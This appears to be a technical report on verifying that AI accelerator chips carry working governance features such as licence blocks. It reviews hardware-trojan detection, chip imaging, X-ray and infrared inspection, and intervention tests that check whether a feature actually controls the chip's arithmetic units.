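Design software routinely calculates how long a signal takes to travel each path through a circuit. The path's slack is the time left over in the clock period. An added gate uses up some of the slack, but so do process variation and dips in the supply voltage. The foundry's transistor model is another source of error, because foundries build a safety margin into the model when they release it and then keep improving the process. Later chips are therefore faster than the model predicts, and a dishonest foundry can hide a trojan's delay in the difference.

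LASCA corrects for these effects in four steps:

1. Calculate each path's slack from the layout, allowing for the voltage that its gates will probably receive.
2. Measure the slack on real chips by raising the clock frequency until the path fails. Sort the chips into fast, normal and slow groups, and average each path's slack over a group.
3. Train a small neural network on each group to predict the gap between calculated and measured slack. Its inputs are 48 facts about the path, such as the number of gates and the length of wire on each metal layer.
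4. Add the predicted gap to the calculated slack. Flag the path if the measured slack still differs from this by more than four standard deviations of the network's error.

The network trains on the suspect chips themselves. It still learns the effect of a changed manufacturing process rather than the trojan's, because the process change affects thousands of paths and a small trojan affects only a few. Vakil and colleagues tested this by including 20 and then 40 trojan-affected paths in training sets of 4,000 to 21,000 paths, and found that accuracy didn't fall.

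The researchers tested LASCA on three benchmark circuits of 6,000 to 114,000 gates, including an AES circuit and an Ethernet controller. They had no fabricated chips, so they simulated 100 chips for each group in a 32-nanometre process. The network's error had a standard deviation of 6 to 10 picoseconds. The detection threshold for the fast group was therefore 27 to 39 picoseconds, less than the 45-picosecond delay of a simple gate in this process. LASCA detected 80% to 89% of the gates that trojan payloads added to paths, compared with 77% to 80% when the chips weren't sorted by speed. It detected fewer triggers, which add less delay.

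The false alarm rate is less clear. Vakil and colleagues report rates of 0.11 to 0.39 and label them as percentages, but some detection rates in the same rows are written as fractions, such as 0.78 for 78%. If the false alarm rates are fractions too, they are a hundred times higher than labeled. With 4,000 clean paths, a rate of 0.15% would mean six false alarms, and 15% would mean 600. Averaging over *N* chips also divides independent random variation by √*N*, not by *N* as the paper states, so averaging over 100 chips reduces it tenfold.

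LASCA might suit a verifier who trusts the designer but not the foundry, since it could supply the expected delay of the "licence valid" path without a trusted sample chip. A missing licence block would be easier to detect than an OR gate added to that path, because the block's declared paths would fail at every clock frequency. Paths too short to test at the tester's fastest clock need a power measurement instead.

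The assumption that trojans affect few paths could also fail for Petrie's design. If a foundry added the same gate to each of ten thousand identical blocks, a large share of the training data might come from altered paths. The network could then learn the extra delay as normal for paths of that type. A verifier could reduce this risk by training only on paths outside the blocks, but the correction might then be less accurate inside them.

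### What the verifier still has to trust

| Substitute for the golden chip | Source of the expected value | What the verifier has to trust | Would it detect a feature missing from every chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with process monitors | The declared design, corrected by test structures | The design, the process model and the monitors | Yes, if the feature's effect exceeds the remaining error |
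| Predicted electromagnetic spectrum | Simulation of the hardware description | The description and the emission model | Yes, on the same condition |
| Self-referencing | Another region or moment in the same chip | That the two should match, or differ by a known amount | Only if the design predicts a difference within the chip |
| LASCA | Calculated timing, corrected by a neural network | The layout, and that few paths have changed | Yes, if the tester can exercise and read the feature's paths |

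A regulator who trusts the designer can reasonably start from the declared design. The process model is harder to trust because it normally comes from the foundry under suspicion. Monitors and learned corrections make up for an inaccurate model, but they also depend on silicon that the foundry made. To avoid detection, the foundry would have to falsify the model, the monitors and the chip consistently, which is harder than changing the chip alone but still possible.

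If the designer is the suspect, the prediction will include anything the designer put in the files, including backdoors. The regulator could instead require a standard licence block with a published netlist, and perhaps a fixed layout for each manufacturing process. The verifier would then know what the block should contain and could predict its on-off signal without relying on the prover. This would help to confirm that the block was present and perhaps unaltered, but the verifier would still depend on the prover's files for the connections outside the block.

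### Searching for anomalies without a prediction

Some recent methods don't need the chip's design either. Tahghigh and Salmani published three papers in early 2026 on detecting trojans from the statistical structure of a chip's electromagnetic emissions. All three use a Gaussian mixture model and an AES circuit on an FPGA.

Such a model describes a cloud of data points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. Adding clusters always improves the fit, so the software needs a rule for when to stop. The usual one is the Bayesian information criterion,

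BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters in the model, *n* is the number of data points and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the model. The software picks the number of clusters that gives the lowest BIC.

Tahghigh and Salmani's January paper deals with trojans that are always active. Software cuts each trace into short windows, calculates the strength of each frequency in each window, and repeats this with different window lengths. It also measures how consistent each frequency is between runs, then fits a mixture model to group the results into clusters. Tahghigh and Salmani expected the number of clusters in a clean circuit to change with the window length, because short and long windows pick up different phases of the computation. An always-active trojan should make that number steadier. In their experiment, the clean circuit gave more clusters with short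 windows and fewer with long ones, while the circuit with a trojan stayed at about three clusters over the middle range of window lengths.

*Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) extended this to two trojans. One leaked the AES key through eight memory cells and came from the same benchmark design as the trojan tested in January. The other was a ring of 101 gates that oscillated independently of the AES circuit. Software fitted up to ten clusters and recorded how often it reached that limit. It seldom reached the limit for the clean circuit. It often did for the circuit with the leaking trojan, at every window length, and for the circuit with the ring, mainly at short window lengths.

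The leaking trojan therefore reduced the number of clusters in January but kept it near the maximum in March. Tahghigh and Salmani interpret both results as a trojan making the pattern steadier, and in March they warn that the number of clusters isn't enough on its own. But a verifier with a single chip would have to decide what counts as unusually steady. In both experiments, they judged this by measuring the same circuit without a trojan, which is in practice a golden reference, and neither experiment produced a fixed threshold or an error rate. Tahghigh and Salmani also acknowledge that probe position and surrounding noise can affect the results, and that further work is needed on setting the limit on clusters, though limits of 8, 10 and 12 gave the same general pattern.

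*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow* describes a method for detecting trojans that activate on particular inputs. The method converts each electromagnetic trace into an image showing how the strength of each frequency changes over time. An image-recognition network, VGG-16, turns the image into 512 numbers, and further processing condenses them into one. A mixture model then groups the traces from 1,000 encryptions into clusters. The method treats the largest cluster as normal, and *β* is the average probability that a trace belongs to another cluster.

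A chip is suspect only if a second cluster lowers the BIC by at least 10 and *β* is at least 0.20. From 0.30 upwards, the method reports high confidence. With 1,000 traces, a second cluster adds three parameters and therefore a penalty of 3 ln 1,000, or about 21, so it has to improve the fit by more than that. Tahghigh and Salmani report these results:

| Circuit | *β* | Reduction in BIC from a second cluster | Result under the rule |
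|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 0 | −18.7 | Not suspicious |
| Key leak, active from its trigger onwards | 0.495 | 2,760 | High confidence |
| Key leak, triggered twice | 0.397 | 3,251 | High confidence |
| Encryption disabled by one input | 0.212 | 194 | Moderate confidence |
| Encryption disabled by any of several inputs | 0.352 | 135 | High confidence |

The rule detected all four trojans, but they were active far more often than a real one would be. Tahghigh and Salmani expect that a triggered trojan might affect only 2% to 5% of traces, well below the 20% that the rule requires. The trojan with a *β* of 0.212 was active during only 106 of 1,000 encryptions, so around half of the traces in the second cluster must have been ordinary ones. If the software had separated the two kinds of trace perfectly, *β* would have been about 0.11 and the rule would have cleared the chip. The false alarm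 rate is also unknown, because the comparison included only one clean circuit.

None of these methods would detect that a governance feature was missing from every chip, because a chip without the feature has an ordinary statistical structure. They might even flag a chip that has the feature. A usage meter, for example, is an always-active circuit that follows the workload, much like the leaking trojan in the March experiment. A working licence block makes the chip behave differently with valid and invalid licences, so a test with equal numbers of each should produce two clusters and a *β* of about 0.5. The verifier could take those clusters as a sign that something was responding to the licences, but the verifier already knows which traces belong to which licences, so comparing the two sets directly would be more sensitive than using software to find them.

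The step used to place the probe may be more useful to a verifier. Tahghigh and Salmani measured the emission at 64 points over the FPGA, with and without the AES circuit. The signal was 32 to 37 millivolts without the circuit and 60 to 80 millivolts with it. This shows, on a small scale, that an electromagnetic map can reveal a wanted circuit. However, Tahghigh and Salmani could remove the circuit by reconfiguring the FPGA, while a verifier can only turn a feature on and off in a finished accelerator.

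### Fast screening of microcontrollers

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to screen large numbers of small chips before they go into equipment. The Cornell researchers see it as a stage between quick functional tests and laboratory analysis, which can take days or weeks per chip. The chips need no security hardware, and the tester needs no design files.

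The method uses a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces artificial power traces, and the other learns to distinguish them from real traces. After training on traces from genuine chips, the second network can score new traces. A high score means that a trace looks unlike those from genuine chips.

Thummala and colleagues tested the method on a single Atmel XMEGA microcontroller running AES encryption. They recorded 2,000 traces with the original firmware, trained on 1,600 and used the other 400 to set the threshold. They then recorded 2,000 traces with firmware that contained four malicious changes. The method flagged 93.2% of these traces at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 97.1% at a rate of 5%. Recording 2,000 traces took minutes, and training took tens of minutes on an ordinary processor.

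Thummala and colleagues also tested each change separately, using 1,000 traces for each. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method flagged every trace from firmware with a conditional trojan and 99.8% of traces from firmware with an added delay loop. It flagged 52.6% of traces from firmware that flipped one bit of the encrypted output, although a logic test with a known answer would have found that change at once. It flagged no traces from firmware with a hidden command that revealed a secret, because the command never ran during the test. The researchers included this command to show that such screening can only cover code that runs during the measurement.

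The perfect result for the conditional trojan needs an explanation because the trojan's extra code runs only when the first byte of the input has one particular value, which is true of about 1 in 256 random inputs. If the inputs were random, the network must have detected something other than that extra code, such as the check for the trigger or a side effect of recompiling the firmware. A detector that reacts to any recompiled firmware would also reject legitimate updates, and Thummala and colleagues say that a new firmware version may require retraining.

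These percentages apply to traces from one chip in one session, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of devices. Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs tests on more chips and in other sessions. The median score was 9.41 for the original firmware and 9.70 for the altered firmware, with the 1% threshold at 9.57. Process variation could give another genuine chip higher scores, and an average increase of just 0.16 would make the method flag about half of that chip's traces.

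"Without trusted hardware" also has a limited meaning, since the procedure begins by collecting traces from authenticated chips. The method still needs a golden reference, which is now the training data. If a verifier trained the network on accelerators that all lacked a licence block, the network would learn their power traces as normal and pass every similar chip. It might even flag the first chip that had the block.

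Once a laboratory had confirmed some chips, the same procedure could help check the rest of the batch against them. At a 1% false alarm rate per chip, screening 10,000 genuine accelerators would flag about 100 for closer inspection. If the test made the governance feature run, it could catch chips whose fuses or firmware had disabled the feature after manufacture. Images of a few samples would probably miss this change.

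## Imaging sample chips to establish a reference

Imaging shows a chip's structure directly, which electrical tests can't do. For example, a decoy that contains an exact copy of the licence block can pass logic and side-channel tests even if the block's output wire leads nowhere, but an image of that wire would reveal the missing connection. A laboratory would also use imaging to authenticate the few chips that serve as the reference for fingerprinting. However, imaging normally destroys the chip, so the verifier still has to use the destroyed chips to draw conclusions about the ones in use.

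### From a chip to a netlist

The semiconductor industry already reverse-engineers chips to analyse failures and to support lawsuits over copied designs, as Baker and colleagues point out. An inspector could follow much the same procedure:

1. Open the package and polish or etch away the chip's layers one at a time. This step supports none of the three claims by itself, and nobody can repeat it on the same chip.
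2. Image each layer with a scanning electron microscope before removing it. The microscope sweeps a narrow beam of electrons over the surface, one small tile at a time. An image of the right area is early evidence that the feature is present, since a missing block would leave a visible gap or some other circuit in its place.
3. Align the images. Software stitches the tiles together and lines up the layers, so that each via (a vertical metal connection) meets the wires above and below it. This supports no claim either, but a mistake here can make a sound wire look cut.
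4. Compare the images with the layout. A match shows that the feature is present and that its shapes are unaltered.
5. Extract the circuit. Software recognises the gates by their shapes and follows the wires between them to produce a netlist. This gives the first structural evidence that the feature is connected.
6. Compare the extracted netlist with the declared one. A match supports "unaltered", and it supports "connected" if the declared netlist is itself sound.

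A verifier who distrusts the declared netlist can still check the extracted one. Let *v* be the "licence valid" signal and *e* the signal that lets the arithmetic units run. Software can search for any combination of inputs and register values that gives *e* = 1 while *v* = 0. With the overriding OR gate in place, *e* is always 1, so the search succeeds immediately, whether or not the designer declared the gate.

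Image comparison also suits a verifier because it detects omissions as well as additions. *EVHA* (2022), an overview of an inspection system from the University of Florida, describes a trojan's footprint as the addition, deletion or change of cells, the standard gate shapes that designers place on a chip. A missing governance feature would appear in the comparison as a very large deletion.

### Four chips compared with their layouts

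In 2023, Puschner and colleagues published electron-microscope images of four chips made on 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes, together with layout files that differed from the chips in a few places. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) analysed the same images with a new method in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. The process names refer to generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Leading AI accelerators are several generations beyond 28 nanometres.

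The images show each chip from the back, at the level of its transistors and lowest vias. Imaging from the back avoids removing all the metal layers one by one, but it shows only which gates the chip contains and where they are, not most of the wiring between them.

Dorschel and colleagues identify a gate by the pattern of its vias, which appear as bright dots. For each type of gate, software aligns 50 examples and keeps the vias that appear in most of them, which removes much of the noise. It then scores the similarity of two patterns *A* and *B* as

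*J* = (vias that match) / (all distinct vias in *A* and *B*).

If the two patterns have 16 distinct vias in total and 12 of them appear in both, the score is 0.75. A gate is suspect if its vias fit another gate type's pattern clearly better than that of the type in the layout. The table shows how both methods did on the original test, in which six gates on each chip didn't match the layout.

| Process | Puschner and colleagues: found | False alarms | Dorschel and colleagues: found | False alarms | Analysis time for the newer method |
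|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 | About 5 hours |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 | 6 to 7 hours |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 | 7 to 9 hours |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 25 to 27 hours |

The newer method found all 24 replaced gates, compared with 21 for the older one. With so few gates, the true miss rate could still be up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. The paper says that the new method reduces false alarms on three of the four chips, but its results show a reduction on only two. On the 65-nanometre chip, the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest combining their method with the older one, which compares whole images of gates and handles such flaws better.

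A person has to check each false alarm. At a minute each, the 91 on the 28-nanometre chip would take an hour and a half, and 5,000 would take two weeks of full-time work. The analysis times in the table are for a laptop and include two to four hours of manual review, but not the microscope's time. The paper doesn't report the microscope's time or the area of the chips, so its results don't give a total time per square millimetre.

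These results are encouraging for confirming that a feature is present. If a licence block of 10,000 gates were missing, the comparison should find thousands of mismatches in one place, so even a method that missed half of them would leave little doubt. Confirming that the feature is unaltered is much harder, because changing a single gate may be enough to defeat it. Images may also fail to show some changes, such as different doping or a substitute gate that looks the same.

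Both teams assumed that the designer was honest but that somebody might alter the layout before or during manufacture. The newer method also derives its reference pattern for each type of gate from the suspect chip itself. This works if most examples are genuine, but a foundry that altered every gate of one type would alter the reference too. Dorschel and colleagues note that the reference patterns could instead come from the foundry's design library, if the library shows where the vias are. The verifier would then have to trust the library.

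*Golden Gates* describes another source of reference images, special circuits that the designer adds to the chip. Software uses these circuits to help classify all the other gates. The method combines fast electron microscopy from the back of the chip with built-in tests for changes to the wiring, and is meant to be nearly as accurate as full reverse engineering and to take a fraction of the time. However, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) argues that a foundry can tamper with any circuit a designer adds to detect trojans.

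### Imaging less of the chip, or more of it at once

Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the scan to a component such as the security module, imaging a random sample of chips, and doing much of the work in parallel.

To estimate the saving, suppose the microscope takes *h* hours to image one square millimetre of one layer. A region of *A* square millimetres with *L* layers then takes

*H* = *A* × *L* × *h*.

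If each pixel is 5 nanometres wide, a square millimetre contains 40 billion pixels. At ten million pixels per second, *h* is about 1.1 hours. The table assumes that the chip has 20 layers and a die of 800 square millimetres, about the size of an H100's, and that area is proportional to the number of transistors.

| Region imaged | Area | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole die | 800 mm² | 17,800 hours, or 2 years |
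| All ten thousand of Petrie's licence blocks | 4 mm² | 89 hours |
| One security module | 1 mm² | 22 hours |

These estimates use assumed speeds and leave out the time for removing layers, moving the sample and repeating failed images. Some layers are also harder to image. *Two Countermeasures* cites an estimate that a high-quality image of the contact layer, where the transistors meet the lowest wiring, takes 16 times as long as one of a metal layer. If one layer in 20 takes that long, the total time for the module rises by 75%, to 39 hours.

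Imaging only the module therefore reduces the imaging by a factor of 800 and exposes fewer of the prover's design secrets. The reduction is smaller for Petrie's design, and the microscope would have to find ten thousand separate places. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a similar tradeoff. Deep integration may make a feature harder for an attacker to disable, but it also makes outside audits harder, so the paper suggests giving the guarantee processor a dedicated block with an open design.

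Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to divide the imaging work. The laboratory could grind each of several chips down to a different layer and image all the layers at once. It could also image the same layer on several chips at once, since it needs more than one sample to remove noise. To divide the work within a layer, the laboratory could use a microscope with many electron beams or slice the chip into pieces. Baker and colleagues note that some mask-writing machines already have 260,000 beams, though those machines draw patterns instead of taking pictures.

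Parallel work shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total microscope time. Imaging each of 20 layers on its own chip with its own microscope would cut the wait for a whole die from two years to about 37 days. It would also use up 20 chips instead of one, which at $30,000 each is $600,000 of accelerators for one set of images. If the laboratory removed layers one at a time, it would need 190 removals instead of 19, because it would have to strip each chip down to the layer being imaged. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that parallel work would be expensive.

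Using a different chip for each layer also weakens the evidence, since the images form a composite and no single chip is imaged in every layer. If 5% of the chips had a wire cut in one layer, imaging 20 chips this way would have only a 5% chance of revealing the cut, because only one of the 20 would provide an image of that layer.

Imaging only the module is cheap, but it can't confirm that the feature is connected, because the "licence valid" wire continues past the module's boundary, where the images end. Somebody could cut the wire or add the overriding OR gate a micrometre outside the boundary, and every image of the module would still match the layout.

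The verifier could follow the wire, which might not take many more pixels because a strip 10 millimetres long and 10 micrometres wide has an area of only 0.1 square millimetres. But the wire changes layers, passes through gates that strengthen the signal, and probably branches to many arithmetic units. The verifier would also need to image the far ends, because an arithmetic unit might ignore the signal or be enabled by a different one.

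### X-rays

X-ray ptychography can show transistors and wiring in three dimensions without removing any layers. The beam moves over the sample in small overlapping steps, and a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each step. Software then calculates the structure that would produce all the recorded patterns, and combines scans from many angles into a three-dimensional image.

At a synchrotron in Hamburg, *BeST* (2026) imaged a microcontroller made in a 40-nanometre process, recording 2,116 patterns at each angle. Each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, in the image was 8.8 nanometres wide. The image cannot show detail finer than this, and resolution is often coarser than the voxel size.

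*High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports a resolution of 4 nanometres, which was enough to show individual transistors in a commercial chip from a 7-nanometre process. The main obstacle is therefore now speed rather than resolution. According to Fattaruso in *Physics Today*, collecting the data took 40 hours, and a brighter X-ray source could in theory reduce that to one.

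The experiment recorded about 14,000 resolution elements per second. If each one is a cube 4 nanometres wide, 40 hours covers about 130 cubic micrometres, or a cube 5 micrometres on a side. One of Petrie's blocks would be about 20 micrometres square. If its wiring and transistors are 10 micrometres thick, scanning it would take 52 days at this rate, or 31 hours with the brighter source. A module of one square millimetre would take about 350 years, or 9 with the brighter source. Aidukas and colleagues say X-ray methods lack the throughput for large-scale inspection, and they are developing faster scans that exploit the regular structure of chips.

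*Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022) mentions an X-ray microscope called Velociprobe, which collects data much faster by scanning continuously instead of stopping at each point.

Most of these scans need a tiny piece of the chip, because the sample has to rotate in the beam and a whole die is too wide to image edge-on. Laminography, a variant that tilts the sample instead, suits flat objects. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites a resolution of 18.9 nanometres for laminography on chips from a 16-nanometre process.

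Few verifiers have a synchrotron. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) explains that chip factories want their own X-ray instruments because they need failure analysis results within about a day, although synchrotrons will always be faster and show finer detail. It gives resolutions of 100 to 150 nanometres for some laboratory instruments based on electron microscopes. That is far too coarse to show the gates of a current accelerator, but it may show the wider wires in the upper layers.

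Researchers often call X-ray imaging non-destructive, but that doesn't necessarily mean the chip still works afterwards. In the method described in *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), sample preparation disables the chip, but the measurement can be repeated. This repeatability could be valuable between rival states, because two laboratories that distrust each other could scan the same sample. If the first laboratory instead polished away the sample's layers, the second would have nothing to check.

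### Infrared light and lasers

Infrared inspection can leave the chip working. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light (University of Florida, *Lecture 18 Optical Inspection Principle*, 2021), so a microscope can image the transistors through the back of the die. Metal wiring blocks the view from the front. Bellemare, who wants users to be able to check chips against open designs, points to an infrared technique by the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang.

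The wavelength of the light limits the resolution. The smallest separation that a conventional microscope can resolve is roughly

*d* = *λ* / (2 × NA),

where *λ* is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Silicon becomes transparent at a wavelength of about 1.1 micrometres. A good lens in air has an NA of about 0.9, so *d* is about 0.6 micrometres. A silicon lens pressed against the die can raise the NA to about 3.3, which reduces *d* to about 0.17 micrometres.

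An H100 averages one transistor per 0.01 square micrometres. A square 0.6 micrometres wide therefore contains about 37 transistors, and one 0.17 micrometres wide contains about three. Adato, Uyar and colleagues (2016) warned in *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* that the resolution and throughput of optical imaging were too limited for nanoscale circuits.

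Infrared light could still help check larger structures. One of Petrie's blocks would be more than 30 resolvable spots wide even with the lens in air, so an infrared image might show whether a circuit of roughly the right size and texture was in the right place. The image couldn't distinguish a licence block from a similar-looking imitation.

Designers can make the infrared image more informative by modifying the fill cells, the inert cells that occupy unused space. *Detecting Hardware Trojans using backside optical imaging of embedded watermarks* (Zhou, Adato et al., 2015) proposes making these cells reflect near-infrared light strongly, so that their positions form a bright pattern that serves as a watermark of the layout. An attacker who replaced fill cells with a trojan's gates would leave dark spots in the pattern.

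The pattern could also reveal that someone had replaced a governance feature's block with ordinary fill, because an area that should be mostly dark would be bright. A prover could avoid detection this way by filling the area with useless gates. The watermark provides no information about the wires, and the designer has to include it from the start. If the verifier distrusts the designer, a match shows only that the chip has the pattern the designer chose.

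Laser logic-state imaging also shows what the circuit is doing. The tester stops the clock, varies the supply voltage slightly at a known frequency and scans a laser over the back of the die. Transistors that are switched on alter the reflected light at that frequency, so the scan maps the chip's ones and zeros. *Trojan-D2* (Parvin, Goli and colleagues, 2023) proposed using this kind of optical probing to find trojans in a processor designed for a 28-nanometre process.

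A verifier could make one laser map of the chip with a valid licence and another with an expired one, and see which parts change. This might show the signal reaching the arithmetic units, which an ordinary image can't show. But the laser has the same resolution limit as other infrared light, so on a leading accelerator each spot would mix the states of several transistors. There seems to be no public figure for this method's resolution on a current accelerator process.

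### From destroyed samples to the chips in use

Suppose a laboratory images ten chips from a shipment of 10,000 and confirms all three claims for each. These results can support conclusions about the other 9,990 only if the verifier, not the prover, drew the sample at random from all the chips that the claim covers. A sample drawn at the factory, for example, provides no evidence about chips that somebody swaps in later at the data centre.

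A random sample supports claims about the whole shipment, such as an upper limit on the share of bad chips that depends on the sample size. It can't show whether any particular remaining chip is good. To check the remaining chips, the verifier needs a non-destructive measurement for comparing them with the sampled ones, such as a power or electromagnetic fingerprint taken from every chip. An infrared image could provide a second comparison. Either comparison is useful only if a chip without the feature would give a noticeably different result.

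Shared masks make it easier to generalize from the samples to other chips. Petrie and Aarne point out that a guarantee processor on the main die shares a mask with the rest of the accelerator, which makes it harder to divert some of the chips before the processor is added. If the processor is a separate component, images of some units wouldn't reveal that it was missing from others. Even with a shared mask, the verifier needs the linking measurement to rule out a second mask set.

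Imaging sample chips reveals little about the fuses and firmware of the other chips, and it could expose the samples' private keys. Bellemare warns that attackers can use imaging to read secrets stored in fuses, and an inspection laboratory could do the same. If a destroyed chip's private key remained on the register, anyone who had read the key could sign location reports for a chip that no longer existed. The verifier should therefore revoke the key of every chip it sends for imaging.

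## Testing whether the feature controls the accelerator

A governance feature is connected if changing its state changes what the chip's arithmetic units can do, whichever route work takes to reach them. Correct answers and a matching power fingerprint can't confirm this connection, because a decoy can produce both, so the verifier has to change the feature's state and observe the rest of the chip.

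Suppose the chip completes a workload at rate *R*_on with permission and *R*_off without it. The share of the work that escapes control is

*ε* = *R*_off / *R*_on.

A fully connected feature has an *ε* of zero for every workload. If the verifier allows up to 5%, that limit has to apply to the workload with the highest *ε*, because an owner who wanted unlicensed computing would run that one.

### The intervention test

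Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes what a chip with offline licensing should do. After secure boot, the chip looks for an unused licence and refuses all computation until it has one. It then records the licence's number, counts down the permitted clock cycles and halts at zero. A verifier could test this behaviour in five steps:

1. Run a fixed workload with a valid licence, and record the chip's output rate and power.
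2. Let the licence expire. For secure boot, restart the chip with invalid firmware instead.
3. Check that useful output stops.
4. Measure power or electromagnetic emission to confirm that the arithmetic units have stopped too.
5. Restore permission, check that the work resumes at its former rate, and repeat the test at random times.

No one seems to have publicly tested this procedure on an AI accelerator, so it is still a proposal. Engineers could practise on existing products, since O'Gara and colleagues mention that Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions of its chips.

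The licence for the test should be short. Petrie's example licence permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last almost seven days at 1.7 billion cycles per second. A licence for 10¹¹ cycles would last 59 seconds. If the verifier picks the number of cycles at random and the chip stops at the right moment, the test also shows that the chip is counting correctly.

The invalid firmware used to test secure boot should include a copy of the valid firmware with one bit flipped, and an old version with a genuine signature, which the chip should reject if its rollback protection works. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a device called the CEC that authenticates the firmware before the GPU may start. The verifier would need to confirm that the GPU doesn't start when the CEC rejects the firmware.

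Checking for "useful" output takes some care. In Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, each of the thousands of small licence blocks does a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that work, so the chip might return wrong results instead of none. The verifier therefore has to check whether the results are right. If the workload is multiplying matrices *A* and *B*, there is a cheap way to check the chip's answer *C*. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares

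*A*(*Br*) with *Cr*.

With 4,096 rows, the check takes about 100 million operations, compared with 137 billion for the full multiplication. Each entry in the two vectors corresponds to one row of *C*, so the comparison also shows which rows are wrong. A wrong row can match by chance, but repeating the check with new vectors soon makes that very unlikely. Using whole numbers avoids mismatches caused by rounding.

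Step 4 is necessary because a chip could stop sending results but keep calculating, and store the results until the inspector leaves. The share of the arithmetic that continues is roughly

(*P*_off − *P*_idle) / (*P*_on − *P*_idle),

where *P*_on and *P*_off are the chip's power with and without permission, and *P*_idle is its power when no arithmetic is running. For example, if a chip draws 700 watts at work, 100 when idle and 130 after its licence expires, about 5% of the arithmetic may be continuing. Whole-chip power is useful here because the arithmetic units can draw hundreds of watts, far more than a licence block does.

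The verifier has to measure idle power while the arithmetic units can't run, for example by holding the chip in reset. Otherwise, hidden work could raise the baseline too. The verifier should also let the chip cool before measuring *P*_off, because a hot chip leaks more current. A prover could run hidden work at a lower voltage, which uses less energy per operation, so the true share may be higher than the estimate. An electromagnetic probe over the arithmetic units could help show whether the remaining 30 watts come from there or from elsewhere, such as the memory interface.

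When permission returns, the first new results should take the usual time to arrive. If a backlog of correct results arrives at once, the accelerator kept computing while permission was withheld.

### Finding out what stopped the chip

A chip with a decoy could still pass this test if its firmware reads the same licence as the decoy and idles the arithmetic units when the licence expires. The expired licence would then cause both the decoy's refusal and the chip's halt, but the refusal wouldn't cause the halt. The prover could later load firmware that ignores the licence.

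To rule this out, the verifier has to change the feature's output while the licence stays valid. The designer could provide a test register that can force the "licence valid" signal to 0 but never to 1. If the arithmetic continues with the signal at 0, the signal doesn't control it. The register would be little help to someone trying to compute without a licence, because it can only withhold permission, but a saboteur might use it to stop the chip.

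Firmware could also monitor the signal and idle the chip in response. The delay before the chip idles gives some indication of whether firmware is involved, since a direct wire can act within a few clock cycles and firmware usually takes much longer. A laboratory could get stronger evidence by cutting the wire on a sample chip with a focused ion beam. But Petrie points out that most common ion beam machines are too coarse for the features of advanced chips.

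The table shows what each result of the basic test could mean.

| Result of withholding permission | Genuine feature | Decoy | Partial connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output stops, power falls to idle, and both recover with permission | Expected | Possible if firmware or another circuit stops the chip | Possible if this workload used only controlled units |
| Output stops but power stays high | Expected only if the declared feature blocks data and leaves the arithmetic running | Possible if the chip is hiding its results | Likely if the feature controls the output but not the arithmetic |
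| Output slows down, or only some of it is correct | Expected only if the rule permits reduced performance | Possible if firmware limits the chip's speed | Expected, and the correct share gives an estimate of *ε* |
| Output and power don't change | Failure, unless the licence had not really expired | Expected | Possible if this workload used only uncontrolled units |
| Output stops and doesn't return with permission | Possible fault in the feature or the test | Possible if the chip crashed for another reason | Possible for the same reasons |

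All three kinds of chip could produce the best result (the top row), so the test is much better at detecting a bad connection than at confirming a good one.

### Routes, modes and times that the test misses

An owner could rewrite a workload to use only the parts of the chip that no licence block controls, an attack Petrie calls execution bypass. For example, a licence might control the floating-point units but not the integer units. O'Gara and colleagues list the integer units as the ones for high-speed matrix multiplication, so leaving them uncontrolled would be a large gap. They also describe limits that apply to only one of a chip's capabilities, such as memory transfers. A rule that allowed such limits would need separate tests for whatever each limit was meant to prevent.

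The verifier should therefore repeat the test for each kind of arithmetic unit, each number format and each operating mode, including low-power and debugging modes. A chip with three kinds of unit, six formats and five modes has up to 90 combinations. At ten minutes each, testing them all would take 15 hours. This is practical, but the tests only cover routes that the prover has declared or the verifier has thought of.

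A bypass could also stay inactive during the test. If it were active in a random 1% of runs, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of catching it. Repeated tests would almost certainly miss a bypass that only a secret value could activate, like a trojan with a rare trigger. Unannounced tests on ordinary customer workloads would at least keep a chip from passing if the feature controlled it only on the standard test matrices. A later firmware update could still disconnect a feature that had passed every test.

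### Covering every route in the declared design

Analysing the design can cover routes that nobody thought to test. Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner describe one approach, information-flow tracking, which attaches a tag to each piece of data and updates the tags as the system computes. If data tagged "unlicensed" reaches the output of an arithmetic unit, there is a route around the licence.

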